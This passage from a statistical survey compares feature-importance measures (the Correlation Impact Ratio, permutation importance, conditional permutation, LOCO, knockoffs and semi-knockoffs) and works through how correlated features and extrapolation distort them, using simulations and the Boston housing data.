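Like the straight-line version of FIRM, the ratio misses relations that rise and then fall. For s = x² with x standard normal, it is ½. Sengupta and colleagues report a similar failure on a sinusoidal relation. They give the score as 0.005, although their formula should give about 0.5 for a missed relation. On a benchmark with known importances, the rank correlation between their ranking and the true one was only 0.29.

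They also tested predictors using only the eight top-ranked features. Average accuracy on classification tasks was 0.62 for the Correlation Impact Ratio, 0.76 for the spread of partial dependence and 0.77 for permutation importance. The ratio's lower accuracy may be due to its sign. If an analyst sorts features by the raw ratio, a feature that strongly lowers the output ends up last, so it would be better to sort by distance from ½.

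The main advantage is speed. On most of the 29 data sets, using 20% to 40% of the rows largely preserved the top features and cut running time by a factor of three to nine. A group version for clusters of correlated features adds up the products of all members before computing the ratio. That sum depends on each member's units, so switching one feature from kilometres to metres can change its group's score.

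*Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to predictors with several outputs and to explanations for individual classes, but its basic definition is a different formula. Let m be the midpoint between the mean of the feature and the mean of the output. The new ratio divides the squared distances of the two means from m by the average squared distances of the individual values from m. No term pairs a feature value with the output for the same example, so shuffling the feature values would not change the result.

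As printed, the formula cannot measure dependence. In Examples A and B all means are zero, so every feature gets zero. If a feature has mean 10, the output has mean 0 and both have variance 1, the ratio is 50/52, or 0.96, even when the two are independent. Adding a constant to the feature also changes the ratio, but it does not change the result of the 2025 version. The paper nevertheless states that the ratio is zero under independence and rises with the squared correlation, and it reports a rank agreement of 0.98 with a correlation-based method on linear data. The printed formula would be unlikely to produce that agreement, so the experiments may have used another one. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 2025 formula is the better choice.

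## Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse predictions become when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across the rows of the data. FIRM and the Correlation Impact Ratio instead describe how a predictor's score changes with a feature in real data.

### Breiman's procedure

In 2001 Breiman, in *Random Forests*, introduced this measure together with the forests themselves. Each tree in a random forest learns from a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them. These "out-of-bag" examples can serve as test data for that tree. For each input variable, the procedure has four steps:

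1. After building a tree, shuffle the variable's values among the tree's out-of-bag examples and leave every other column alone.
2. Run the altered examples down the tree and save the predicted classes.
3. After the last tree, let the trees that did not train on an example vote on its class, and count how often the vote is wrong.
4. Report the percentage increase over the error rate with all variables intact.

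Breiman obtained the importances of all the variables from a single run of a forest with 1,000 trees, without a separate test set. In one example, the forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A forest trained on the votes on that issue alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

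His other example, on diabetes, already showed the trouble with correlated features. Variable 2 came out as the most important, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for all the variables. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables are identical, a forest picks each about equally often, and shuffling either one increases the error by about the same amount, although the second adds nothing to the first.

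The idea does not depend on forests. For any trained predictor s and loss L, the importance of xj is

E[ L(y, s(x with x′j in place of xj)) ] − E[ L(y, s(x)) ],

where y is the target and x′j is a new value drawn from the feature's own distribution, independently of everything else. Shuffling the column in a large data set approximates this. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the first term by the second instead of subtracting, so a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. They need the ratio for studying whole classes of accurate predictors. It is undefined for a perfect predictor, whose original loss is zero, so the difference is more convenient for Examples A and B.

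Breiman's permutation method leaves the trained forest unchanged and shuffles only the data it classifies. Zien and colleagues describe the method as "retraining the model" on shuffled data and dismiss it as computationally demanding. That objection applies only to methods that do retrain after shuffling, which measure something else. Zien and colleagues also object that the permutation method covers only input variables, which is correct.

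### The formula for a linear predictor

Let s be linear with weight w on xj, let the loss be the squared error, and let e = y − s(x) be the predictor's error before shuffling. Replacing xj with x′j changes the score by w(x′j − xj), so the squared error becomes

e² − 2w·e·(x′j − xj) + w²(x′j − xj)².

The first term is the original loss, which the measure subtracts. Because x′j is independent of e and has the same mean as xj, the second term averages to 2w·Cov(e, xj). In the third, x′j and xj are independent values with the same variance, so their squared difference averages to 2Var(xj). The importance is therefore

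2w²Var(xj) + 2w·Cov(e, xj).

If the errors are uncorrelated with the feature, as least squares guarantees on its training data, only 2w²Var(xj) remains. Removing the feature's information by setting xj to its mean in every row would raise the loss by w²Var(xj). The scatter of the wrong values that shuffling puts in adds the same amount again, hence the factor of 2. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) also gives a version that averages the score over the redrawn values before computing the loss. For a linear predictor, this version equals w²Var(xj) and ranks the features in the same order.

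The covariance term matters for methods that shrink weights. Suppose y = x plus noise, and ridge regression learns s = 0.5x. Shuffling x then raises the loss by Var(x), twice what the short formula gives, because the predictor's errors still contain half the effect of x. The term can also make an importance negative. If y = −x but the predictor is s = x, shuffling x halves the loss. Fisher and colleagues say such cases are possible but hard to interpret.

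In Examples A and B the predictors make no errors, so the short formula applies. In Example A it gives (2, 0) for s = x1 and (0.5, 0.5) for s = (x1 + x2)/2. In Example B it gives (4, 2). None of these values depends on the correlation between the features. Halving them and taking square roots gives both Friedman's sensitivity index and the partial-dependence measure in the vip package. For a linear predictor with uncorrelated errors, the three measures rank the features in the same order.

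### The case for shuffling

Outside linear predictors, permutation importance is the best of the three. It handles the two cases where Friedman's index fails. For the predictor that returns 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, shuffling x1 makes the answer wrong half the time, so the importance is 0.5, where the index gives zero. For s = x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), x1 gets an importance of 2, while x2, which adds only a steep but tiny ripple, gets 0.0001. Permutation importance also succeeds on the exclusive-or of two fair bits, where exact FIRM gives each bit zero. Shuffling either bit makes a perfect predictor wrong half the time, so both bits get 0.5.

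*Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) criticizes permutation importance but notes that it takes little computation, works with any learning method, has no tuning parameters and, as an average, is statistically very stable. The method takes one more pass of the data through the predictor for each feature. It does not require estimating an average score at each value of the feature, the step that makes FIRM hard to compute.

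Permutation importance, like exact FIRM, does not change when a feature is recoded one-to-one. For permutation importance, this also holds in every sample, however small, because shuffling the recoded values into the same order produces exactly the same scores.

Finally, the measure shows what this particular predictor relies on. If the formula does not contain a feature, shuffling that feature changes nothing and its importance is exactly zero. The converse also holds when the target is the predictor's own output. The importance is then the average squared change in the score, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this average is zero only if the predictor does not depend on the feature. The measure is useful to someone who runs a deployed predictor. Fisher and colleagues suggest using it to find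 the inputs that need precise measurement, or the circumstances in which a model may fail. If a database fault attached incomes to the wrong applicants, the expected rise in the loss would be the permutation importance of income.

### Combinations that never occur

Suppose a medical predictor uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status assigns the value "pregnant" to men and women alike. Hooker and Mentch point out that if half the patients are men, the measure then depends on predictions for pregnant men as often as on predictions for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the predictions for them are a by-product of how the learning method fills gaps. Evaluating a predictor at inputs unlike any in its training data is called extrapolation.

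Numerical features have the same problem, though it is less obvious. In Example A, the difference x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of 0.45 in real data and 1.41 after shuffling. x1 and x2 differ by more than 1.34 in about a third of the shuffled points, but in fewer than 3 in 1,000 real points.

This does not invalidate the calculation for the two predictors in Example A, because their formulas are known for all inputs. But a learned predictor is known to be accurate only where there were data to test it, so its permutation importance can misstate what matters in the underlying relationship even when its predictions on real cases are excellent.

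### The Hooker and Mentch simulation

Hooker and Mentch tested this with an outcome whose true formula they knew:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x1 and x2. Those two were linked by a Gaussian copula, which amounts to drawing two normal variables with a chosen correlation and converting each to its percentile. The correlation was 0 in one condition and 0.9 in the other.

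Since a uniform variable on this range has variance 1/12, the true formula has these permutation importances, whatever the correlation:

| Feature | Coefficient | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| x6 | 0 | 0 |
| x7 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| x8 | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| x1 to x5 | 1 | 0.167 |
| x9 | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| x10 | 1.5 | 0.375 |

They drew 2,000 observations and trained a random forest, a linear model, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes. They computed the importances by shuffling the training data, and for the forest they also used the out-of-bag version. They repeated all of this 50 times and averaged the features' ranks.

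With independent features, all three learning methods ranked the features correctly, including the tie among x1 to x5. With a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear models kept the correct order.

A follow-up varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. This time x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, so they should have ranked below x3, x4 and x5. In small samples, any correlation lifted them above those three, especially with the out-of-bag version. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, their average rank, counting from the least important feature, never fell below 5, when it should have been 4.

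Analysts often select features by removing the one with the lowest importance, retraining the model and repeating. Hooker and colleagues warn that, on data like these, this procedure could keep both features in a correlated pair and discard others that predict better.

### How a forest fills an empty corner

To see where the inflation comes from, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 points from a smaller problem, y = x1 plus a little noise. The feature x2 has no effect on y, but the same copula gives it a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The data lie along the diagonal of a square, and the corners where one feature is large and the other small are nearly empty.

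A decision tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts, for each rectangle, the average outcome of the training points in it. The shuffled point x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.1 has a correct score of 0.9 but almost no training points near it, so its rectangle has to extend to the diagonal. If the tree has cut mainly on x1, the rectangle contains training points with large x1, and the prediction is close to 0.9. If the tree has cut mainly on x2, the rectangle contains points with small x2, which also have small x1, and the prediction is close to 0.1. Many trees do cut on x2, because each cut in a forest is limited to a random subset of features and x2 is a good substitute for x1 wherever there are data.

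The forest averages these predictions and outputs something in between. It has learned the correct function along the diagonal, but in the corners its score depends on x2. Shuffling x2 therefore makes the predictions worse, and x2 gets a positive importance even though it is irrelevant.

This explains the undeserved importance of x2, but not why x1 and x2 both rose in the larger simulation, where they had equal effects. Hooker and Mentch add that the trees cut more often on the correlated pair because the two features together carry a stronger signal. With a correlation of 0.9, the sum x1 + x2 has nearly twice the variance it would have if the features were independent, and a single cut on either one captures most of that variation.

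The out-of-bag version probably makes matters worse, because it averages the increase in loss over individual trees. Suppose x1 and x2 are nearly identical, and half the trees have learned 2·x1 and the other half 2·x2. The forest then computes x1 + x2, and shuffling x1 raises its loss by the correct 0.167. But the loss of individual trees rises by 0.667 for half of them and by zero for the rest, which averages to 0.333.

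Neural networks err in another way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the small problem and found that their predictions differed more the farther a point was from the data. This variation adds to the squared error, so it inflates the importance of any feature whose permutation moves points into the region without data.

### Testing the critique

In this simulation, the linear models' importances stayed correct despite the same correlated features and impossible combinations of values, which is the best evidence about what causes the errors. Hooker and Mentch conclude that permutation importance is misleading only when the features are correlated and the learning method is flexible. Extrapolation is harmless if the predictor extrapolates correctly, as a linear model does here because the true relationship is linear.

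Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with different software. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests again inflated the importance of x1 and x2, but the neural networks stayed close to the correct values, like the linear models. The networks had also learned the function almost perfectly. Their mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, while the forests' was 0.12. So flexible models do not always have this fault. It depends on how far the learned function departs from the true one in the empty regions, which varies with the learning method and even the training procedure.

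Shuffling can distort importances more for a simple-looking model than for a forest. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with all pairwise products of the inputs to the Boston housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. The regression had the best test accuracy of the three models they kept, with an R² of 0.92. Yet shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised its squared error by about 220. Always predicting the average price would give a squared error of only 84, the variance of the house values. When the researchers restricted the shuffling to values that are plausible given the other features, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72. Part of that fall is due to the restricted measure's different definition, but a rise of 220 is hard to explain without extreme predictions, which the regression can make because products of inputs can grow very large for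 unusual combinations. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a price outside their range, and its importances on these data were much less affected.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a direct check for forests. They measure how far each shuffled point lies from the training points in the leaves where it ends up, and compare these distances with those from shuffling an artificial feature that is independent by construction. In one of their simulations, six of eight features formed two blocks of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each block. All eight had equal effects, but permutation importance ranked the two independent ones last, and the test flagged the other six. At a correlation of 0.25, the importance of the correlated features was only slightly inflated. The test also flagged the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated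 but determine each other almost completely, so checking a table of correlations is not enough. The test loses power when there are many features and few observations, as with gene expression, because all distances then become similar.

High accuracy does not guarantee reliable permutation importances either. *Random Forests* had no theory of its importance measure, and *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) stresses that a forest may converge to the true relationship as data accumulate even if its permutation importances do not. Permutation importance is averaged partly over cases that do not exist, which accuracy does not measure.

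How much this matters depends on the purpose. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the relationship behind the data, and they explicitly set aside the "model audit", which takes the predictor as fixed and only summarises its behaviour. The forest does respond to x2 in the corners, so an auditor could argue that the importance of x2 is no error, but that response may not affect anyone's prediction. Suppose half of all patients are men, 2% of patients are pregnant, and a predictor ignores pregnancy except that it adds 10 to the score of any pregnant man, which never happens in practice. Shuffling pregnancy status creates pregnant men in 1% of the rows, and the importance of pregnancy is 0.01 × 10² = 1. If the predictor added 100 instead, the importance would be 100, and every real patient's score would still be the same.

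### Which of the four conditions it meets

Permutation importance is universal with respect to predictors, since it needs only their outputs and a loss. Like partial dependence, though, it covers only input variables and groups of them, so it is not universal with respect to features. It also automatically gives zero importance to any feature the predictor does not use.

It meets the condition of invariance to rescaling in full, and for any one-to-one recoding.

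Permutation importance fails the condition against arbitrary choice in the same way as Friedman's index: the importances in Example A remain (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) however strong the correlation becomes. The patients example above shows that the gap has no upper limit, whereas FIRM gives identical importances to any two predictors that agree on all real inputs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) proves that permutation importance also violates one of its reliability conditions when features are correlated or redundant. An analyst who knows which features belong together can shuffle them as a block, which keeps each pair of values intact but gives only one importance for the whole group. In Example A, that importance is 2 under one predictor and 1.9 under the other.

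Permutation importance fails the condition on the use of dependence for every predictor that is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, if the errors are uncorrelated with those functions. The importance of xj is then twice the variance of its own term, whatever the correlations. When the predictor has interactions, importance can depend on the correlations. For s = x1·x2 with standard normal features and correlation ρ, each feature has an importance of 2 + 2ρ², which rises from 2 to 3.62 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.9. Some of that increase comes from comparing real products with products of mismatched values, so even here the measure does not reflect the information a feature carries about the others.

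## Conditional permutation and refitting without the feature

Shuffling a feature breaks its link with the target and also its links with the other features. Two other procedures break only the link with the target. Conditional permutation keeps the trained predictor but redraws the feature from its distribution given all the other features. If the predictor uses sex and pregnancy status, a man's redrawn status is always "not pregnant", so no impossible patient appears. Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, deletes the feature, trains a new predictor on the remaining ones and records how much the loss rises. (A covariate is an input variable.)

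For a trained predictor s, a loss L and a target y, conditional permutation importance is

E[ L(y, s(x with x̃j in place of xj)) ] − E[ L(y, s(x)) ],

where x̃j is a new value drawn from the distribution of xj given the other features, without using y. LOCO is

E[ L(y, s₋j(x without xj)) ] − E[ L(y, s(x)) ],

where s₋j is the retrained predictor.

Both procedures are meant to measure what a feature adds to all the others. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from medicine. Hospitals with many complications after surgery also have high death rates, but the association disappears among patients who were equally ill. The complication rate predicts deaths on its own but adds little once we know how ill the patients were. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through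 Conditional Permutations*, want such a measure to decide whether a medical measurement is worth acquiring in addition to the others.

### The total Sobol index

Suppose the loss is the squared error and the predictor is optimal, so that s(x) is the expected value of y given x. Both importances then depend on a single quantity,

Tj = E[ Var( s(x) | all features except xj ) ].

This is the average variance left in the score when all the other features are known. Dividing it by the score's total variance gives the total Sobol index, so Tj is the unnormalised index.

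LOCO, the increase in loss after refitting without xj, equals Tj. Without xj, the best prediction is the average of s(x) given the other features. Its error is the original error, y − s(x), plus the gap between s(x) and that average. The original error averages zero at every x, so it is uncorrelated with the gap, and the new mean squared error is the sum of their mean squares. The loss therefore rises by the mean square of the gap, which is Tj.

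Conditional permutation importance equals 2Tj. Given the other features, the original score and the score after redrawing feature j are two independent draws from the same distribution, so their difference has twice the variance of a single draw. The original error is again uncorrelated with this difference.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove the factor of 2 for predictors that make no errors. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) also derives it for noisy targets, in the limit of large samples. This result corrects a theorem by Hooker and colleagues that the two procedures give the same value. The paper also proposes Sobol-CPI, a measure that averages the score over k redrawn values before computing the loss. The factor is then 1 + 1/k, and dividing by it recovers Tj.

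For a linear predictor and normally distributed features, Tj is the squared weight of xj times the variance of xj given the other features. In Example A, the variance of x1 given x2 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. In Example B, the variance of x1 given x2 is 1, and the variance of x2 given x1 is 0.5. The importances of (x1, x2) are as follows.

| Example | Conditional permutation | LOCO with optimal refitting |
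|---|---|---|
| A, s = x1 | (0.38, 0) | (0.19, 0) |
| A, s = (x1 + x2)/2 | (0.095, 0.095) | (0.0475, 0.0475) |
| B, s = x1 − x2 | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) |

In Example B, the suppressor variable x2 gets half the importance of x1, which reflects the accuracy lost by deleting x2. FIRM gives x2 zero importance.

Both measures also detect features that matter only in combination. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, consider a target equal to the product of two independent standard normal features, Z and W, plus noise. A third feature, Q, has correlation ρ with Z and no effect of its own. None of the three predicts the target alone, but the optimal LOCO values are 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q.

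In Example A, the importances shrink as the correlation ρ grows. Conditional permutation gives (2(1 − ρ²), 0) for s = x1, and (1 − ρ²)/2 for each feature when s = (x1 + x2)/2. If the features are exact copies, all these values are zero, even though the pair determines the score completely. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) raises this objection to LOCO, which can miss the high value of a group of related features. In a table of gene measurements where each is nearly determined by the others, every gene could look unimportant.

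One remedy is to delete several features together, which *xplainfi* (2026), a guide to an R package, calls leave-one-group-out. In Example A, the pair then has an importance of 1 under the first predictor and 0.95 under the second. But the analyst must choose the groups in advance and learns nothing about differences between features in the same group.

### Permuting within the cells of a random forest

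Conditional permutation needs values of xj that are plausible given the other features. In principle one could shuffle xj among rows that agree on everything else, but a data set with continuous features seldom contains two such rows. Strobl and colleagues use the splits of a random forest to define groups of rows that roughly agree. For each tree, the procedure is:

1. Select the features to condition on, for example those whose correlation with xj is at least 0.2.
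2. Collect all the cutpoints at which the tree splits these features, and extend each cut across the whole space, which produces a grid of cells.
3. Shuffle xj only among out-of-bag examples in the same cell.
4. Record the loss of accuracy, and average it over all trees.

They tested the method on a linear outcome with 12 features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5 and −2 for the first three and 0 for the rest. Ordinary permutation greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. Conditional permutation gave x1 and x2 almost the same importance as x5 and x6, whose coefficients have the same magnitude. It still overstated the importance of the correlated features with small or zero coefficients, but by much less.

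The researchers counted the near-equality as a success, but the exact conditional importance of x1 is only about an eighth of that of x5, because the other three correlated features explain 87% of the variance of x1. The cells were evidently too coarse to hold the correlated features fixed, so the result lies between the ordinary and the conditional measure.

This may also explain why, in a later simulation with larger trees, the same method often ranked x5 and x6 above x1 and x2. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports this simulation and describes the ranking as inconsistent with the model that generated the data. It also reports that the importances of x5 and x6 varied a lot. Larger trees have more cutpoints and therefore smaller cells, which should bring the method closer to its exact definition, under which x5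 does rank higher.

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, make the degree of conditioning a choice by turning the threshold for including other features into a parameter. Changing it moves the measure towards what a feature adds to the others or towards what it predicts alone. A letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, likewise argues that giving high importance to a feature with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong", because there are several concepts of importance for correlated features.

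### Redrawing a feature from its residuals

The grid works only for forests. For any other predictor, Chamma and colleagues fit a second model that predicts xj from the other features. They compute the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values of xj), shuffle them across rows and add them back to the predictions. Fisher and colleagues had suggested the same method earlier. In Example A, x1 is 0.9·x2 plus a residual with a standard deviation of 0.44. A row with x2 = 2 gets a new x1 close to 1.8, whereas ordinary shuffling could give it −1.

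Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that this sampler is correct in the limit if each feature equals a function of the others plus independent noise and the second model learns that function. Normally distributed features satisfy the first condition, but many real features do not. If incomes vary more among older people than among younger ones, shuffling residuals gives some young people income deviations that occur only among older people. For a yes-or-no feature, adding a residual to a predicted probability can give a value such as 0.3 or 1.04. Chamma and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which fits a random forest to the feature and draws new values from the training examples in the same leaf.

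Borgonovo and colleagues address features with a limited range. They simulated two strongly dependent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and found that shuffling residuals moved some points outside the unit square. Their algorithm prevents this by working on a different scale:

1. Replace each value of each feature with its normal score, the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
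2. Fit a nonparametric regression of the normal score of xj on the normal scores of the other features.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the fitted values.
4. Convert each new score back into the value of xj at the same percentile.

The last step keeps every new value within the range of the data. The researchers also prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, that is, if their normal scores are jointly normal.

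If this assumption fails, the algorithm may be no better than ordinary shuffling. For example, points whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of a random angle always lie on a circle. For a given sine, the cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the regression of one normal score on the other is flat. The residual is then the entire score, and shuffling it moves the points off the circle.

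### Restricted permutations in two data sets

Borgonovo and colleagues applied their algorithm to Hooker and Mentch's simulation, in which x1 to x5 have equal coefficients and only x1 and x2 are correlated. They report a true conditional importance of 0.0332 for x1 and x2 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.1667 when all the features are independent. The 0.0332 is a numerical estimate, close to the exact value of 0.0339. The estimates for the other relevant features rise by about 5%, which must be numerical error, because those features are independent of everything else and their importances can't depend on the correlation between x1 and x2.

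Conditioning lowers the importance from 0.1667 to 0.0332 even for the true formula, which extrapolates perfectly, so a lower value after conditioning does not prove that the unrestricted value was wrong. The two measures describe different things and can rank features very differently. Conditional importance ranks x1 and x2 below x7, whose coefficient is only half as large, because x1 and x2 can each nearly replace the other.

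With the new algorithm, the importance values for the linear model and the neural network were close to the true conditional values, while those for the random forest varied more. The researchers also tried two measures based on accumulated local effects, which record how the prediction changes across narrow intervals of a feature. One got both the values and their ranking wrong. The other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3 to x5, as if there were no correlation.

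The Boston housing data provide better evidence of extrapolation. Under the linear regression with pairwise products, this algorithm reduced the importance of zoning (ZN) from about 220 to 0.72 and that of the crime rate (CRIM) from about 95 to 0.65. The property-tax rate (TAX) and access to highways (RAD) became the most important features. Unrestricted shuffling of ZN had produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and the restricted version removed most of that tail.

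The researchers also applied SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide one prediction among the features, and it produced a large error for house 63. The regression predicted 6.0 for this house and the actual value was 8.8, on a scale where the average is 22.5, but SHAP attributed 448 to TAX. SHAP had combined the house's features with values from other houses, and the regression predicted −1,000 for one of these combinations. SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so large negative contributions from other features must have offset the 448. The neural network was less affected overall, but unrestricted shuffling still gave RAD about four times as much importance as restricted shuffling did.

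### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that serves as a control. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, developed a version that assumes the features' distribution is known but makes no assumption about how the target depends on them. Knockoffs must contain no information about the target beyond what the real features contain, and swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs unchanged.

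For each feature, the analyst computes a statistic that is positive if the feature looks more important than its knockoff and negative if it looks less important. If a feature adds nothing to the others, either sign is equally likely, so the number of clearly negative statistics indicates how many of the clearly positive ones are due to chance. For example, if 20 features score higher than their knockoffs by at least some margin and one scores lower by at least that margin, the method estimates the share of false discoveries as (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. The analyst can set the margin to keep the expected share, called the false discovery rate, below a chosen level.

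Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, use knockoffs to measure feature importance. They replace a feature with its knockoff and record the rise in the loss, without retraining the predictor. The procedure works with any learning method, any loss and any valid way of generating knockoffs.

Borgonovo and colleagues combine this idea with normal scores and state that the result again equals 2Tj. This holds only if the knockoff is also independent of the feature it replaces, given the other features, which the definition of knockoffs does not require. In Example A, the usual symmetric construction produces a knockoff of x1 whose correlation with x1 is 0.8, and the importance for s = x1 is 0.40 instead of 0.38. The difference is small here, but the two methods gave very different results on the Boston data, where their knockoff method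 still gave ZN an importance of 54, compared with 0.72 for shuffled residuals.

### Retraining without the feature

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, introduced LOCO as a measure that stays meaningful even if the working model is wrong. They split the data in half and train two predictors on one half, one with the feature and one without it. On the other half, they compute how much the absolute error of each prediction grows when the feature is missing. They then use simple tests, such as counting how often the error grows, to check whether the typical increase is above zero.

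One demonstration of LOCO used 200 simulated observations of 500 features, five of which affected the outcome. A lasso trained on half the data kept 17 features, including all five relevant ones. LOCO intervals for the five lay well above zero, and those for the other 12 were centred around zero. All 500 features were independent, so the demonstration did not test how LOCO handles correlation.

These intervals describe the two predictors that the researchers happened to train. In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) instead define importance as a property of the data, namely the predictive accuracy that the best possible predictor loses when a feature is withheld. Accuracy can mean the share of variance explained, the share of correct classifications or another standard criterion. With squared error, their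 measure is Tj for the optimal predictor, divided by the variance of the outcome.

Nobody knows the best possible predictor, so an analyst has to use trained ones instead. Williamson and colleagues show that this does little harm because accuracy is almost flat near the optimum, so a small error in the predictor changes accuracy only by an amount on the order of the error squared. If the predictors converge fast enough, the usual confidence intervals are valid. They recommend measuring a predictor's accuracy only on data that wasn't used to train it, and rotating the data so that every observation is used for both training and evaluation.

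The intervals fail for features with no importance, because the best predictors with and without the feature are then identical. As the sample grows, the estimated importance and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. Williamson and colleagues solve this by estimating the accuracy with the feature and the accuracy without it on separate parts of the data. Each estimate then has its own sampling noise, which does not cancel in the difference, so a standard test works for large samples.

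The extra noise makes real effects harder to detect. In a linear simulation with 100 features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that this version of LOCO detected few relevant features and was the only method tested that did not keep false positives at the intended 5%. They add that conditional permutation has the same problem of vanishing variance, which Chamma and colleagues did not address when they proposed a normal test for it.

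LOCO also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a new predictor for every feature. Tabular foundation models reduce this computation. They are pretrained networks that receive the training table as context and make predictions without updating their weights, so "refitting" only requires removing a column from the context. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two such models with three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net in 48 simulated scenarios with known importances. When the outcome consisted only of products of features, the average rank correlation between the LOCO estimates and the true importances was 0.73 to 0.75 for the foundation models and 0.65 to 0.71 for the boosted trees. The elastic net did much worse because it cannot represent products. LOCO approaches Tj only to the extent that the learning method finds the optimal predictor, both with and without the feature.

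### Double robustness

Both procedures depend on two fitted models. LOCO uses a predictor of the target fitted with the feature and another fitted without it, while conditional permutation uses one predictor of the target and a model of the feature given the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for a feature that adds no information about the target, conditional permutation importance converges to zero if either model is good. They call this property double robustness.

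Suppose first that the model used to redraw a feature from the others is exact. In Example A, let the real outcome be x1 and the trained predictor be (x1 + x2)/2. The predictor uses x2, although x2 gives no further information about the outcome once x1 is known. Redrawing x2 given x1 leaves the joint distribution of x1 and x2 unchanged, so the mean squared error stays at 0.05 and the importance of x2 is exactly zero. If the target were the predictor's own output instead, the importance of x2 would be 0.095. The choice of target therefore determines whether conditional permutation describes the data or the predictor.

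Suppose instead that the model of the feature is poor but the predictor does not depend on the feature. Replacing the feature's values then leaves the predictions unchanged, so the importance is zero. Ordinary shuffling gives the same result, so this half of the guarantee is not specific to conditional permutation. It also requires the strong assumption that the predictor does not depend on an irrelevant feature anywhere, even in regions without data. The forests in Hooker and Mentch's simulation violated this assumption because their scores depended on an irrelevant feature in the empty corners.

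If both models are fairly good, the error of conditional permutation depends on the product of their errors. For a linear outcome with normal features and n training examples, its average error for an irrelevant feature shrinks as 1/n², while LOCO's shrinks only as 1/n because LOCO compares two separately trained predictors whose errors don't cancel. With ordinary least squares, for example, the predictor without the feature has one fewer weight to estimate, so its expected squared error is smaller by about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. LOCO therefore tends to be slightly negative for an irrelevant feature.

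In a nonlinear simulation with 50 correlated features, LOCO's values for irrelevant features varied more than conditional permutation's, even though conditional permutation used a simple lasso to model the features. However, the features were normally distributed, which is the best case for such a model.

Double robustness concerns only features that add nothing, so it helps an analyst decide which features to discard but does not guarantee accurate importance values for the rest. For a formal test, the researchers compare the losses before and after redrawing the feature, using examples that the predictor did not see in training. The probability of a false positive is at most the chosen level plus the distance between the estimated and the true conditional distribution of the feature, so a poor estimate weakens the guarantee.

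### Semi-knockoffs

Reserving examples for the test leaves fewer for training, which hurts most when data are scarce. Ordinary knockoffs avoid the split but are hard to combine with a black-box predictor. Their theory requires that the statistic for one feature stay the same when another feature is swapped with its knockoff. Comparing losses under a fixed predictor, as Watson and Wright do, does not meet this requirement, because replacing any input changes both losses.

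Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, avoid both problems by never using the feature's original value. They create two replacements for xj. One combines a prediction of xj from the other features with a shuffled residual. The other is built the same way, but its prediction also uses the target y. They then compare the predictor's losses with the two replacements.

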